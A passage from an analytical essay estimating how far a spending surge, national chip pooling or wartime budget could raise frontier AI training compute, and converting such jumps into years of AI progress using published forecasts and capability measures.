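Larger runs also break down more often. Sevilla and colleagues note that when Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 servers, it could not run for more than a day or two without a failure that staff had to find and repair. With the same failure rate per server, a cluster a hundred times larger would stop every 15 to 30 minutes. Developers have since become much better at recovering from failures, or the runs of 2025 would have been impossible. Tootoonchian still named fault tolerance as what OpenAI would need for the next tenfold increase.

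More chips do little to shorten the preparation for a large training run. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so developers test it at several sizes, and each test has to finish before they can plan the next. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than OpenAI had expected. The trial runs are also part of the R&D spending that looks available for a larger final run. A developer that cancelled them to free the chips would start its largest run knowing less about whether it would work.

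Serving users takes the other half of OpenAI's compute, and about a billion people use its products. If it moved those chips to training for three months, it would lose much of the revenue that pays for them, and many of its customers could switch to a competitor within days. Cloud companies would have to break contracts to do the same. A government could force companies to accept such losses in an emergency, but it would face complaints from the businesses that rely on the same data centres.

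The table gives the arithmetic limit of each factor, calculated from the figures for late 2025 and early 2026. It also gives a range, based on judgement, that allows for these difficulties.

| Factor | Arithmetic limit | Plausible range | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the developer's chips | 9x | 1.5x to 3x | Experiments and paying users |
| Length of the run, after allowing for the later finish | 1.5x | 1x to 1.5x | Better chips and algorithms for those who wait |
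| Pooling by contract or merger | 3.5x | 1.1x to 1.7x | Owners that need their own chips |
| Pooling by the US government | 6x | 2x to 4x | Links between sites, mixed chips, legal powers |

The range for the share ends at 3x. Using all of OpenAI's research chips would allow 4x, but some experiments have to continue during the run. For companies, the range for pooling starts with a rental like Anthropic's, minus a small loss from linking the sites, and ends with a merger of the two largest independent developers. The government's range assumes it could use between a third and two thirds of the chips in the country. Multiplying the top figures together would overstate the total, because a run that uses several owners' chips also needs more trial runs and breaks down more often.

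## How to calculate the largest jump in training compute

The largest possible jump depends on how many chips a project has, how big a share of them it gives to one run, and how long the run lasts. Each factor counts only as far as it goes beyond what the trend would have brought by the same date:

**compute jump = (chips ÷ planned chips) × (share ÷ usual share) × (run length ÷ usual length)**

The four cases below start at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Roughly 16 million were running worldwide, about 11 million of them in the United States. If OpenAI's total keeps quadrupling each year and the world's keeps tripling, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, OpenAI will have 7 million at the end of 2026 and about 110 million at the end of 2028. "After one year" means a run that starts on the chips available at the end of 2026, compared with the run the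 developer would otherwise have started that day.

The low values leave the run's share and length as usual, so they show what the chips alone add. The high values triple the share and extend the run to about nine months. The longer run gives 1.5x after allowing for the later finish, so the two changes together give 4.5x. A developer could attempt both without spending more.

| Case | Chips after one year | Jump after one year | Chips after three years | Jump after three years | What binds |
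|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer spends ten times its planned budget | 2.5–3.9x | 2.5–18x | 1.2–1.5x | 1.2–7x | Money, then chip supply |
| Company triples its capex in a year | 1.2–1.4x | 1.2–6x | 1.0–1.6x | 1.0–7x | Sites and deliveries |
| National project pools most US chips | 1.6–3.2x | 1.6–14x | 0.9–1.8x | 0.9–8x | Control of other owners' chips |
| Wartime share of GDP | 1.6–4.5x | 1.6–20x | 1.5–4.3x | 1.5–19x | Factory output |

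The high values are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because reaching them requires every factor to be favorable at once. Even a 20x jump equals only 2.2 years of growth at 4x a year.

### Ten times the planned budget

Money is the first limit, because only a government could provide the full $500 billion in a year. Private investors might fund at most about a doubling of OpenAI's budget, which would give it 1.6 times as many chips as planned. With the full $500 billion, chip supply becomes the limit, and OpenAI would have 3.9 times as many chips as planned. If only half of the extra chips are running by the end of the year, it would have 2.5 times as many running as planned.

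Tripling the run's share is easier here than in the other cases, because the extra chips have no customers yet. If a run normally takes 12 per cent of OpenAI's chips, as unofficial estimates for early 2026 imply, tripling its share to 36 per cent of the enlarged stock would use less than half of the extra chips. Researchers and paying users could still get all the chips they had been due.

The lead would shrink quickly. If OpenAI returned to its plan after one year of tenfold spending, it would have only 1.2 times its planned stock at the end of 2028, because two more years of quadrupling would make the extra purchase small by comparison. Spending $500 billion in each of the three years would leave it at 1.5 times the plan. The plan would call for about $450 billion in 2028, so spending ten times the plan that year would take $4.5 trillion, or 14 per cent of current US GDP.

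A run of three to nine months on the new chips would end 15 to 21 months after the money arrived, but it could take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. If that holds for a surge, a model trained with ten times the usual compute would appear about a year late. The usual compute would have quadrupled in that year, so the model would be only 2.5x above the trend.

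### Tripled capex

Hyperscaler capex has been growing about 1.7x a year, so a company that triples its capex spends only 1.8 times what the trend predicts. If it normally buys 15 per cent of the year's chips, and the elasticities match the earlier example, it buys 1.6 times as many chips as planned and ends the year with 1.4 times its planned stock. Most of the 6x in the table therefore comes from moving chips to the training run rather than from the extra spending.

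SpaceX showed in 2026 that private finance can cover an increase of this size. Sites, power and deliveries are harder to secure. SpaceX's plan to triple its capex again in 2027 depends on adding about 10 gigawatts in a year.

The calculation also assumes that the company is already at the frontier. SpaceX's AI division had about a third as many chips as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so it would need almost three times as many to match OpenAI. After three years, a company that had returned to its planned spending would have almost no lead left. One that kept its capex at 1.8 times the trend would have 1.6 times its planned chips.

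### A national pool

A project that pools existing chips is limited by how many it can take from their owners and connect, rather than by how quickly factories can make new ones. At the end of 2025, the United States had about six times as many chips as OpenAI, but OpenAI's stock has been growing faster than the country's, and the ratio falls to 4.8 by the end of 2026. If the project can use between a third and two thirds of the country's chips, it has 1.6 to 3.2 times OpenAI's planned stock. The resulting high value of 14x is close to the 16x that follows from Berg and Ho's estimate. They put every chip into one run, but expected fewer chips.

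Delay reduces the jump most in this case. By the end of 2028 the whole country would have only 2.7 times as many chips as OpenAI planned to have, so a third of the country's chips would be fewer than OpenAI's planned total. The project would gain most in its first year, when it would also have to settle its legal powers, rewrite software for several kinds of chip and carry out trial runs.

### A wartime share of GDP

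If the United States spent the same share of GDP as it did at the peak of spending in the Second World War, it would now spend $12.3 trillion a year. The calculation assumes that spending reaches this level immediately, although it took four years during the war.

With a supply elasticity of 0.25, factories would make 1.7 times their planned output for 2026, or about 54 million H100-equivalents instead of 32 million. The government would get about 50 million of them, about 28 million more than the whole country would otherwise get. At 670 watts each, those extra chips would need about 19 gigawatts. If half of the extra chips were running by the end of the year, and the project could use two thirds of all the chips in the country, it would have 4.5 times OpenAI's planned stock.

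A wartime budget is 25 times the $500 billion in the first case, but its high value after one year is only 20x, compared with 18x in the first case, because the same factories limit how many chips either buyer can get. The wartime budget mainly makes the jump last longer, because the government keeps taking most of the new chips each year. Supply also has time to grow. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. The high value after three years assumes that the supply elasticity rises to 1 by then. The low value assumes that it stays at 0.25 and that the project can use only a third of the chips.

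War could also have the opposite effect. If fighting over Taiwan had stopped all deliveries at the start of 2026, the United States would have kept its 11 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.6 times what OpenAI alone was on course to have a year later, and a tenth of its projected total for the end of 2028.

### Common errors

Multiplying two limits overstates the possible jump when both count the same chips. At the end of 2025, the five largest AI developers together had 3.5 times as many chips as OpenAI, and the United States had about six times as many. Multiplying the gain from merging the five developers by the gain from pooling the country's chips would give 21 times OpenAI's stock, or about 36 million H100-equivalents, when the whole world was running only 16 million. The result is too high because the national pool already contains most of the chips the five companies use.

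The calculation can count the same chips twice, once as chips that a developer buys and again as chips that it pools. In the earlier elasticity example, a developer that had planned to buy 10 of the year's 100 chips buys 60 instead, taking 36 of them from other buyers. Pooling all 100 chips that buyers had planned to purchase would give the developer ten times its planned 10. Multiplying this tenfold increase by the sixfold increase from buying gives 600 chips, but factories make only 114.

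A third error is to apply today's price to a wartime order. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $12.3 trillion would pay for about 320 gigawatts of data centres, enough for some 480 million H100-equivalents. That is nine times as many as factories could deliver in the first year. The 320 gigawatts is also about two thirds of average US electricity generation in 2023, which was 477 gigawatts by Epoch AI's figures.

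Counting the chips used in the final run catches all three mistakes. The 20x wartime run passes this check because it would use about 11 million of the 47 million H100-equivalents then running in the country.

### Ceilings based on what somebody could pay

Earlier attempts to find a ceiling mostly started from budgets. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years. Absolute limits seemed far away because the largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

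Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could pay for such growth. Even with chips getting cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about four years, and $200 billion, 1 per cent of US GDP at the time, in five to six years. A new kind of hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would let the growth continue for only three or four more years.

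In 2022, *AI and Compute*, a report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the 2018 trend and projected that a single model would cost as much as the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every data-centre GPU in the world for three years.

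The trend broke long before it reached any of these limits. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* reports evidence that growth was already slowing when OpenAI published its analysis. Tenfold annual growth from AlphaGo Zero would have produced a run of 2 × 10³² FLOP by October 2026. The slower trend of 4.2x a year gives about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

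Carey was right that the growth could not last, but no known training run has come near his spending caps. Grok 4's cost $490 million, about a fortieth of his private cap. Total budgets are much larger. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and worldwide AI capex approached $1 trillion, a sum that had seemed remote in 2018.

Lohn and Musser also saw that the old trend was ending. They expected a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 to take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4. They thought future progress would have to rely on more modest increases in compute, but the compute used in frontier runs kept growing about fourfold a year.

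In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed that nobody would spend more than 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP on one training run, a cap that is still untested. She based it on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes Cotra's projected path towards that cap, in which a run costs $1 billion by 2025 and the cost then doubles about every two years to roughly $100 billion in 2040. Cotra got the 2040 figure by estimating what a large technology company could raise from its cash and by borrowing, and allowing for a whole project to cost two to ten times as much as its final run.

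Her 2025 forecast of $1 billion was somewhat too high, since Grok 4 cost about half that, but her growth rate now looks too low. If the cost of a run keeps growing 3x a year, it will reach $100 billion in 2030, a decade earlier than she expected. Other forecasters did worse. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months after the tournament closed, cost about $40 million.

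### Ceilings based on chips and power

In 2024 Epoch AI asked what would be physically possible by 2030 and arrived at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated a separate limit for each of four constraints:

| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
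| Delays as signals pass through the model and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its estimate has held up so far, since growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029 and the unofficial estimates for early 2026 lie on that line. Its forecast of about 30 gigawatts for AI in the United States by 2030 now looks low, as SpaceX alone is aiming for 13 by the end of 2027. Its assumption about how much capacity would go into a single run is much further from today's practice. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would hold a third of American AI capacity and put 80 per cent of that into one run, or 26 per cent of the total. A run on 200,000 H100s in early 2026 would have used less than 2 per cent of the total.

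The same pattern appears in Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean was close on money and hardware:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| Leading company's compute bill, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | About $16 billion (OpenAI) |
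| Leading company's compute bill, 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Largest run finished by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | About 1.3 × 10²⁷ (unofficial) |

The last row is about three times too high because Dean assumed that a leading company would use 40 per cent of its compute for training runs, a much larger share than final runs seem to take. Hardware probably did not hold developers back. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on compute trends, calculates that the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips due at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

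Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest spending forecast. In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that companies would put many trillions of dollars into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade. That is likely to come true, since AI capex is near $1 trillion a year. A single $1 trillion cluster is much further off. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, it would have a capacity of 20 to 26 gigawatts, while the largest sites of 2026 have between one and two. Aschenbrenner may have been too cautious about the size of training runs. Berg and Ho calculated that a data centre of the scale he expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than he estimated.

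### Why the largest multiple keeps falling

A limit can rise every year in dollars or chips while the jump it allows gets smaller. What matters is whether ordinary spending grows faster than the limit does:

**headroom in t years = headroom now × (growth of the limit ÷ growth of ordinary spending)ᵗ**

One per cent of US GDP is now $325 billion. That is almost 50 times the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, 20 times the $16 billion it spent in 2025, and 6.5 times the $50 billion planned for 2026. If OpenAI triples its budget again in 2027, a $325 billion project would be only about twice that budget. Using the 2024 multiple in 2026 would overstate the possible surge by a factor of seven.

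Headroom in chips has also been shrinking, though more slowly. A 100-day run on every AI chip in the United States would have been about 50 times the trend if it had started at the end of 2025, and would be about 35 times if it started a year later.

There is likewise a limit to how far the share of compute given to a run, and the run's length, can increase. As Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out, once runs reach their maximum length, training compute can outgrow total compute only by taking a larger fraction of it, which cannot go on indefinitely. Once an increase in share or length becomes normal practice, a surge can no longer add it.

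Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have used up their headroom, growth of 4x a year would require capex to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If capex stayed constant instead, it would keep adding to the stock of chips for years, but training compute would grow more slowly, so a jump of a given size would put a developer further ahead. A fivefold jump equals 1.2 years of growth at 4x a year and 2.3 years at 2x.

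## How to convert a compute jump into years of AI progress

AI progress comes from better training methods as well as more compute, so an ordinary year brings more progress than its extra compute alone would. A jump equal to several years of compute growth therefore brings fewer years of AI progress than that.

In the running example, a developer that spent ten times its planned budget ended the year with about 4.7 times the chips it had planned. If its largest training run uses the usual share of those chips for the usual length of time, the compute jump is also 4.7x, which equals 1.1 years of growth at 4x a year.

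### Adding better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Most estimates include the effect of better training data as well as better algorithms. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a developer can do with the same chips what would have taken three times as many a year earlier. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date.

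If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms add another 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year. The spending surge adds chips but doesn't improve the algorithms, so effective compute still jumps 4.7x. The years-of-trend formula then gives ln 4.7 / ln 12, or 0.62 years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gets a similar growth rate by multiplying 1.5x for cheaper hardware, 2.5x for higher spending and 3x for algorithms. It rounds this down to 10x a year, and at that rate the jump would equal 0.67 years.

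The table applies both conversions to the earlier cases.

| Case | After one year, compute only | After one year, with algorithms | After three years, compute only | After three years, with algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer spends ten times its planned budget | 0.7 to 2.1 years | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 1.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Company triples its capex in a year | 0.1 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.8 |
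| National project pools most US chips | 0.3 to 1.9 | 0.2 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Wartime share of GDP | 0.3 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.2 to 1.2 |

At this rate of algorithmic progress, every figure shrinks by 44 per cent. Even the 20x jump in compute that a wartime budget might buy equals little more than a year of AI progress.

### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year.

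*The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3x a year, but from the price of using models. The price of reaching a given test score fell 5x to 10x a year, or about 3x when the researchers looked only at open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This is weak confirmation, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the two figures describe different things and that cheaper use comes mostly from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation does little for a developer training the largest model.

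Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central rate of 6x a year, but its results range from 1x to 50x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. That guess includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out.

The highest figure, about 60× per year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how fast the least compute any developer has needed to match an existing level of AI capability has fallen. Developers who are catching up can copy methods and distil other companies' models, so this rate is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

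Controlled experiments give lower rates. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast) trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by 12x and better designs by 3.7x. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57x a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates 2.1x a year by extrapolating from small experiments to larger models.

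| Algorithmic progress per year | Source | Value of a 4.7x jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Dwarkesh Podcast; Gundlach | 0.8 years |
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.7 years |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 0.6 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 0.5 years |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 0.4 years |
| 60x | MIRI | 0.3 years |

The faster algorithms improve, the fewer years of progress a given compute jump is worth. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factof nearly 40, but the number of years changes by less than a factor of three because the formula uses logarithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of 2x to 6x a year for algorithms and about 5x a year for training compute, which makes the jump worth 0.5 to 0.7 years.

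### Gains that appear only at large scale

These conversions assume that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed individual improvements and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them combined, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. The 2024 study had estimated a gain of about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023.

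Much of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9x at an easy performance target and 29x at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating the trend lines to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352x gain from switching to an early Transformer. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain the researchers can explain.

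If algorithms save more compute in larger runs, a compute jump also brings some algorithmic progress with it. Suppose training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, algorithms improve by a factor *a*, and a share *s* of that improvement comes from growth in compute. Then:

**years of progress = ln(jump) × (1 + s × ln a / ln g) / (ln g + ln a)**

With *g* = 4 and *a* = 3, the 4.7x jump is worth 0.62 years if *s* is 0, 0.87 years if *s* is 0.5, and 1.1 years if *s* is 0.88. The result at *s* = 0.88 is about the same as for compute alone, because at that value the jump speeds up both kinds of progress.

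The true share is probably below 0.88, since the Transformer already saves some compute in small runs. The evidence is also thin. Epoch AI notes that the researchers extrapolated from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP up to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the argument, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Here *A* is the quality of the available algorithms and *T* is training compute. While *T* is below *A*, capability grows with the square of compute, so a 4.7x jump in compute raises capability by a factor of 22. Once *T* exceeds *A*, the same jump raises capability by a factor of only 4.7.

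The paper also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up compute. If so, a sudden jump could make a training run larger than the developer's methods were designed for, and 0.6 years would be the better estimate.

### What a jump adds to measured capability

Effective compute is an input, so the result is worth checking against what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from about 40 tests into one scale, so researchers can compare models even after older tests become too easy.

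Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family share algorithms and data but differ in training compute. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39 units, so a 4.7x jump would add 0.26. The best models have been improving by 0.55 units a year, so the jump is worth about half a year of progress.

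The published index uses a different scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Comparing those two models on both scales puts the jump at roughly 6 to 8 points on the published scale. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but only 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. At the slower rate, the jump would be worth more than a year of progress.

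A second measure is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that if algorithms stay the same, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to training compute to the power 0.454. By this estimate, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and 4.7 times the compute doubles it.

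The time a doubling saves depends on how fast horizons are already growing. They doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models.

| Measure | Gain from a 4.7x jump | Usual growth | Value in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scale of Ho and colleagues | 0.26 units | 0.55 units a year | 0.5 |
| Published Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 to 8 points | 14 points a year | 0.4 to 0.5 |
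| Time horizon, longer trend | Doubles | Doubles every 7 months | 0.6 |
| Time horizon, recent trend | Doubles | Doubles every 3.5 months | 0.3 |

The four results are close together partly because they share data. The first two use the same relationship between compute and capability, which also produced the 6x rate of algorithmic progress. That relationship varies between the Llama families, and across its full range the jump converts to 0.3 to 0.6 years of AI progress.

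The horizon estimate comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their largest model used about a thirteenth of Grok 4's compute, and the gains level off somewhat near the top of the compute range. Some of the levelling off disappears when Whitfill and colleagues adjust for how well each model balanced its size and training data. If it is real, a jump from today's frontier would increase the horizon by less than a factor of two.

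### A compute slowdown in reverse

These estimates leave out what the extra compute could do for research. Whitfill and colleagues include it in a model they built to study the opposite case, a slowdown in compute. It works as follows:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute.
3. Compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate.

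Over time, the horizon then grows at a rate proportional to compute's growth rate. If compute grows 2x a year instead of 4x, horizons take twice as long to double. The researchers apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50 per cent success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

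Under the model, if compute grew 16x in a year instead of 4x, that year would eventually produce two years' progress. A lasting 4.7x jump would be worth the full 1.1 years, because the extra experiments would lead to better algorithms. The researchers expect algorithms to adjust within months at today's growth rates.

This result depends on compute being the main limit on research. When Whitfill and colleagues add research staff to the model, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In that version, a surge without extra researchers would still be worth about a year of progress. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects companies short of compute to invest more in algorithms. A company with plenty of compute might invest less in them and lose some of the gain.

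A 4.7x jump therefore seems worth about half a year of AI progress when the larger model is ready, and perhaps a year if the developer keeps its extra chips and uses them well for research.

### Why a jump could be worth less

Larger training runs need more data. If a developer increases model size and data in equal proportion, 4.7 times the compute requires 2.2 times the data, and 20 times the compute requires 4.5 times. Developers can pay experts to write new material, but they cannot quickly enlarge the public web. Most of the text collections in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment were different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock of text.

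Developers also train on text written by other models, though its value at the frontier is uncertain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it. Even a slowdown would matter here, because a compute surge adds only months of progress.

Extra compute for reinforcement learning may also bring smaller gains than it did at first. In this form of post-training, developers reward a model's successful attempts at tasks. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning.

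That is good evidence that the method works, but it does not show how much another 4.7x increase would add. OpenAI's first large increases were unusually cheap, and they coincided with the discovery of reasoning methods, which Epoch AI says improved results on some tests about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute. A surge can pay for more of the same training but cannot repeat that discovery. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to measure the returns.

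The extra time a larger training project takes could cancel the whole gain. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to a project, so a 4.7x increase would add eight months. At 12x a year, the same increase is worth only seven and a half months of progress. The developer would then release its model no further ahead than if it had trained an ordinary one, unless it could adopt newer algorithms during the delay.

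### Why a jump could be worth more

A final training run uses a small part of a developer's compute, and a surge also increases the rest. Dean expected a leading company to use about 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments by the end of 2027, 20 per cent to generate training data, and 5 to 10 per cent to run AI systems that help with research. These shares come from a scenario in which AI takes over much of the research, so they are probably high for an ordinary company.

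With 4.7 times the chips, a developer could have 4.7 times as many copies of its models working as assistants. There are some signs that such assistants already help. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

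Running more copies of an AI does not speed up research in proportion, because someone has to divide the work among them and combine the results. Epoch AI argues that this could hold back progress even after AI has taken over AI research. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

The research gain is smaller for the field than for the developer. Most of the extra chips in the elasticity example came from other buyers, so some of the developer's new experiments would replace ones that rivals would have run.

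A jump could also carry a model past the threshold where its scores on a benchmark start to rise. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer just below such a threshold gains much more from a jump than the average trend predicts.

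Scale can also make new methods useful. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2. A much larger run might show that an idea researchers had abandoned works at that scale.

The most important threshold may be the point when AI can do much of AI research. According to the METR paper, substantial automation is likely once time horizons reach tens of hours. A jump that doubled the horizon from 10 to 20 hours could bring that point forward, and the resulting speed-up would add to the jump itself. But the usual trend would produce the same doubling in 3.5 to 7 months, so the surge mainly changes when automation arrives.

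### Progress brought forward and lasting gains

A developer that is ahead for a year may not stay ahead. In the table below, the developer's planned stock of chips at the time of the surge is 1, and it would normally quadruple each year. The surge raises it to 4.7. For simplicity, we assume that no chips wear out and that the largest training run always uses the same share of them.

| Years after the surge | No surge | Surge, then 4x a year | Surge, then planned purchases | Surge, then 2x a year |
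|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 19 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 75 | 20 | 19 |
| 3 | 64 | 301 | 68 | 38 |

Only the developer that keeps growing its compute 4x a year has a lasting gain. It stays 1.1 years ahead of its original plan, but it must buy 4.7 times as many chips as planned in every later year.

If the developer returns to its planned purchases, after three years it has only 6 per cent more chips than it would have had without the surge, so most of its gain was progress it would have made later anyway.

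The last column shows a surge that slows later growth, perhaps because the developer spent its reserves, took on debt or committed all the power it could get. The developer still reaches a stock of 16 about three months early, but it falls behind its original plan after 2.2 years and reaches 64 about nine months late. If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it would slow down too.

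Even without a surge, Epoch AI expects the leading developers' compute to grow more slowly once they have used up their headroom, though it does not expect progress to stop. A surge just before that point would use up the remaining headroom sooner, but the lead it creates could also last longer.

Some benefits could outlast the lead in chips. A developer that learned a better training method from the larger run could keep using it after its compute returned to the planned level. A more useful model could also bring in revenue to pay for the next chip purchase. Rivals may learn the method too, in which case the whole field would keep the gain.

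## Whether a spending surge would come as a surprise

A lead of several months helps a developer more if its rivals don't expect it. Rivals that see a surge coming can order their own chips, and a government can decide whether to step in. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks there should be plenty of warning before this kind of change, because investment in anything profitable grows gradually. He made this argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and defended it in a 2021 online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, who expects much more sudden change.

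Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being useful to being far more capable than people. Christiano expects the world economy to double within four years before it first doubles within a single year, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Why money should arrive gradually

Applied to compute, the argument runs as follows:

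1. If more compute pays, somebody is already buying it.
2. Weaker AI systems earn money before stronger ones exist, so investors learn what compute is worth and developers can afford more of it.
3. Spending is therefore high long before AI reaches any decisive threshold, such as the ability to take over AI research, and little room is left for a sudden increase.

Christiano argues that if a developer can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on an AI that would only transform it. Spending that doubles every six months quadruples in a year, which is how fast Anthropic's compute budget has been growing. If a tenfold surge were profitable, everyone would until then have been spending only a tenth of what would have been profitable.

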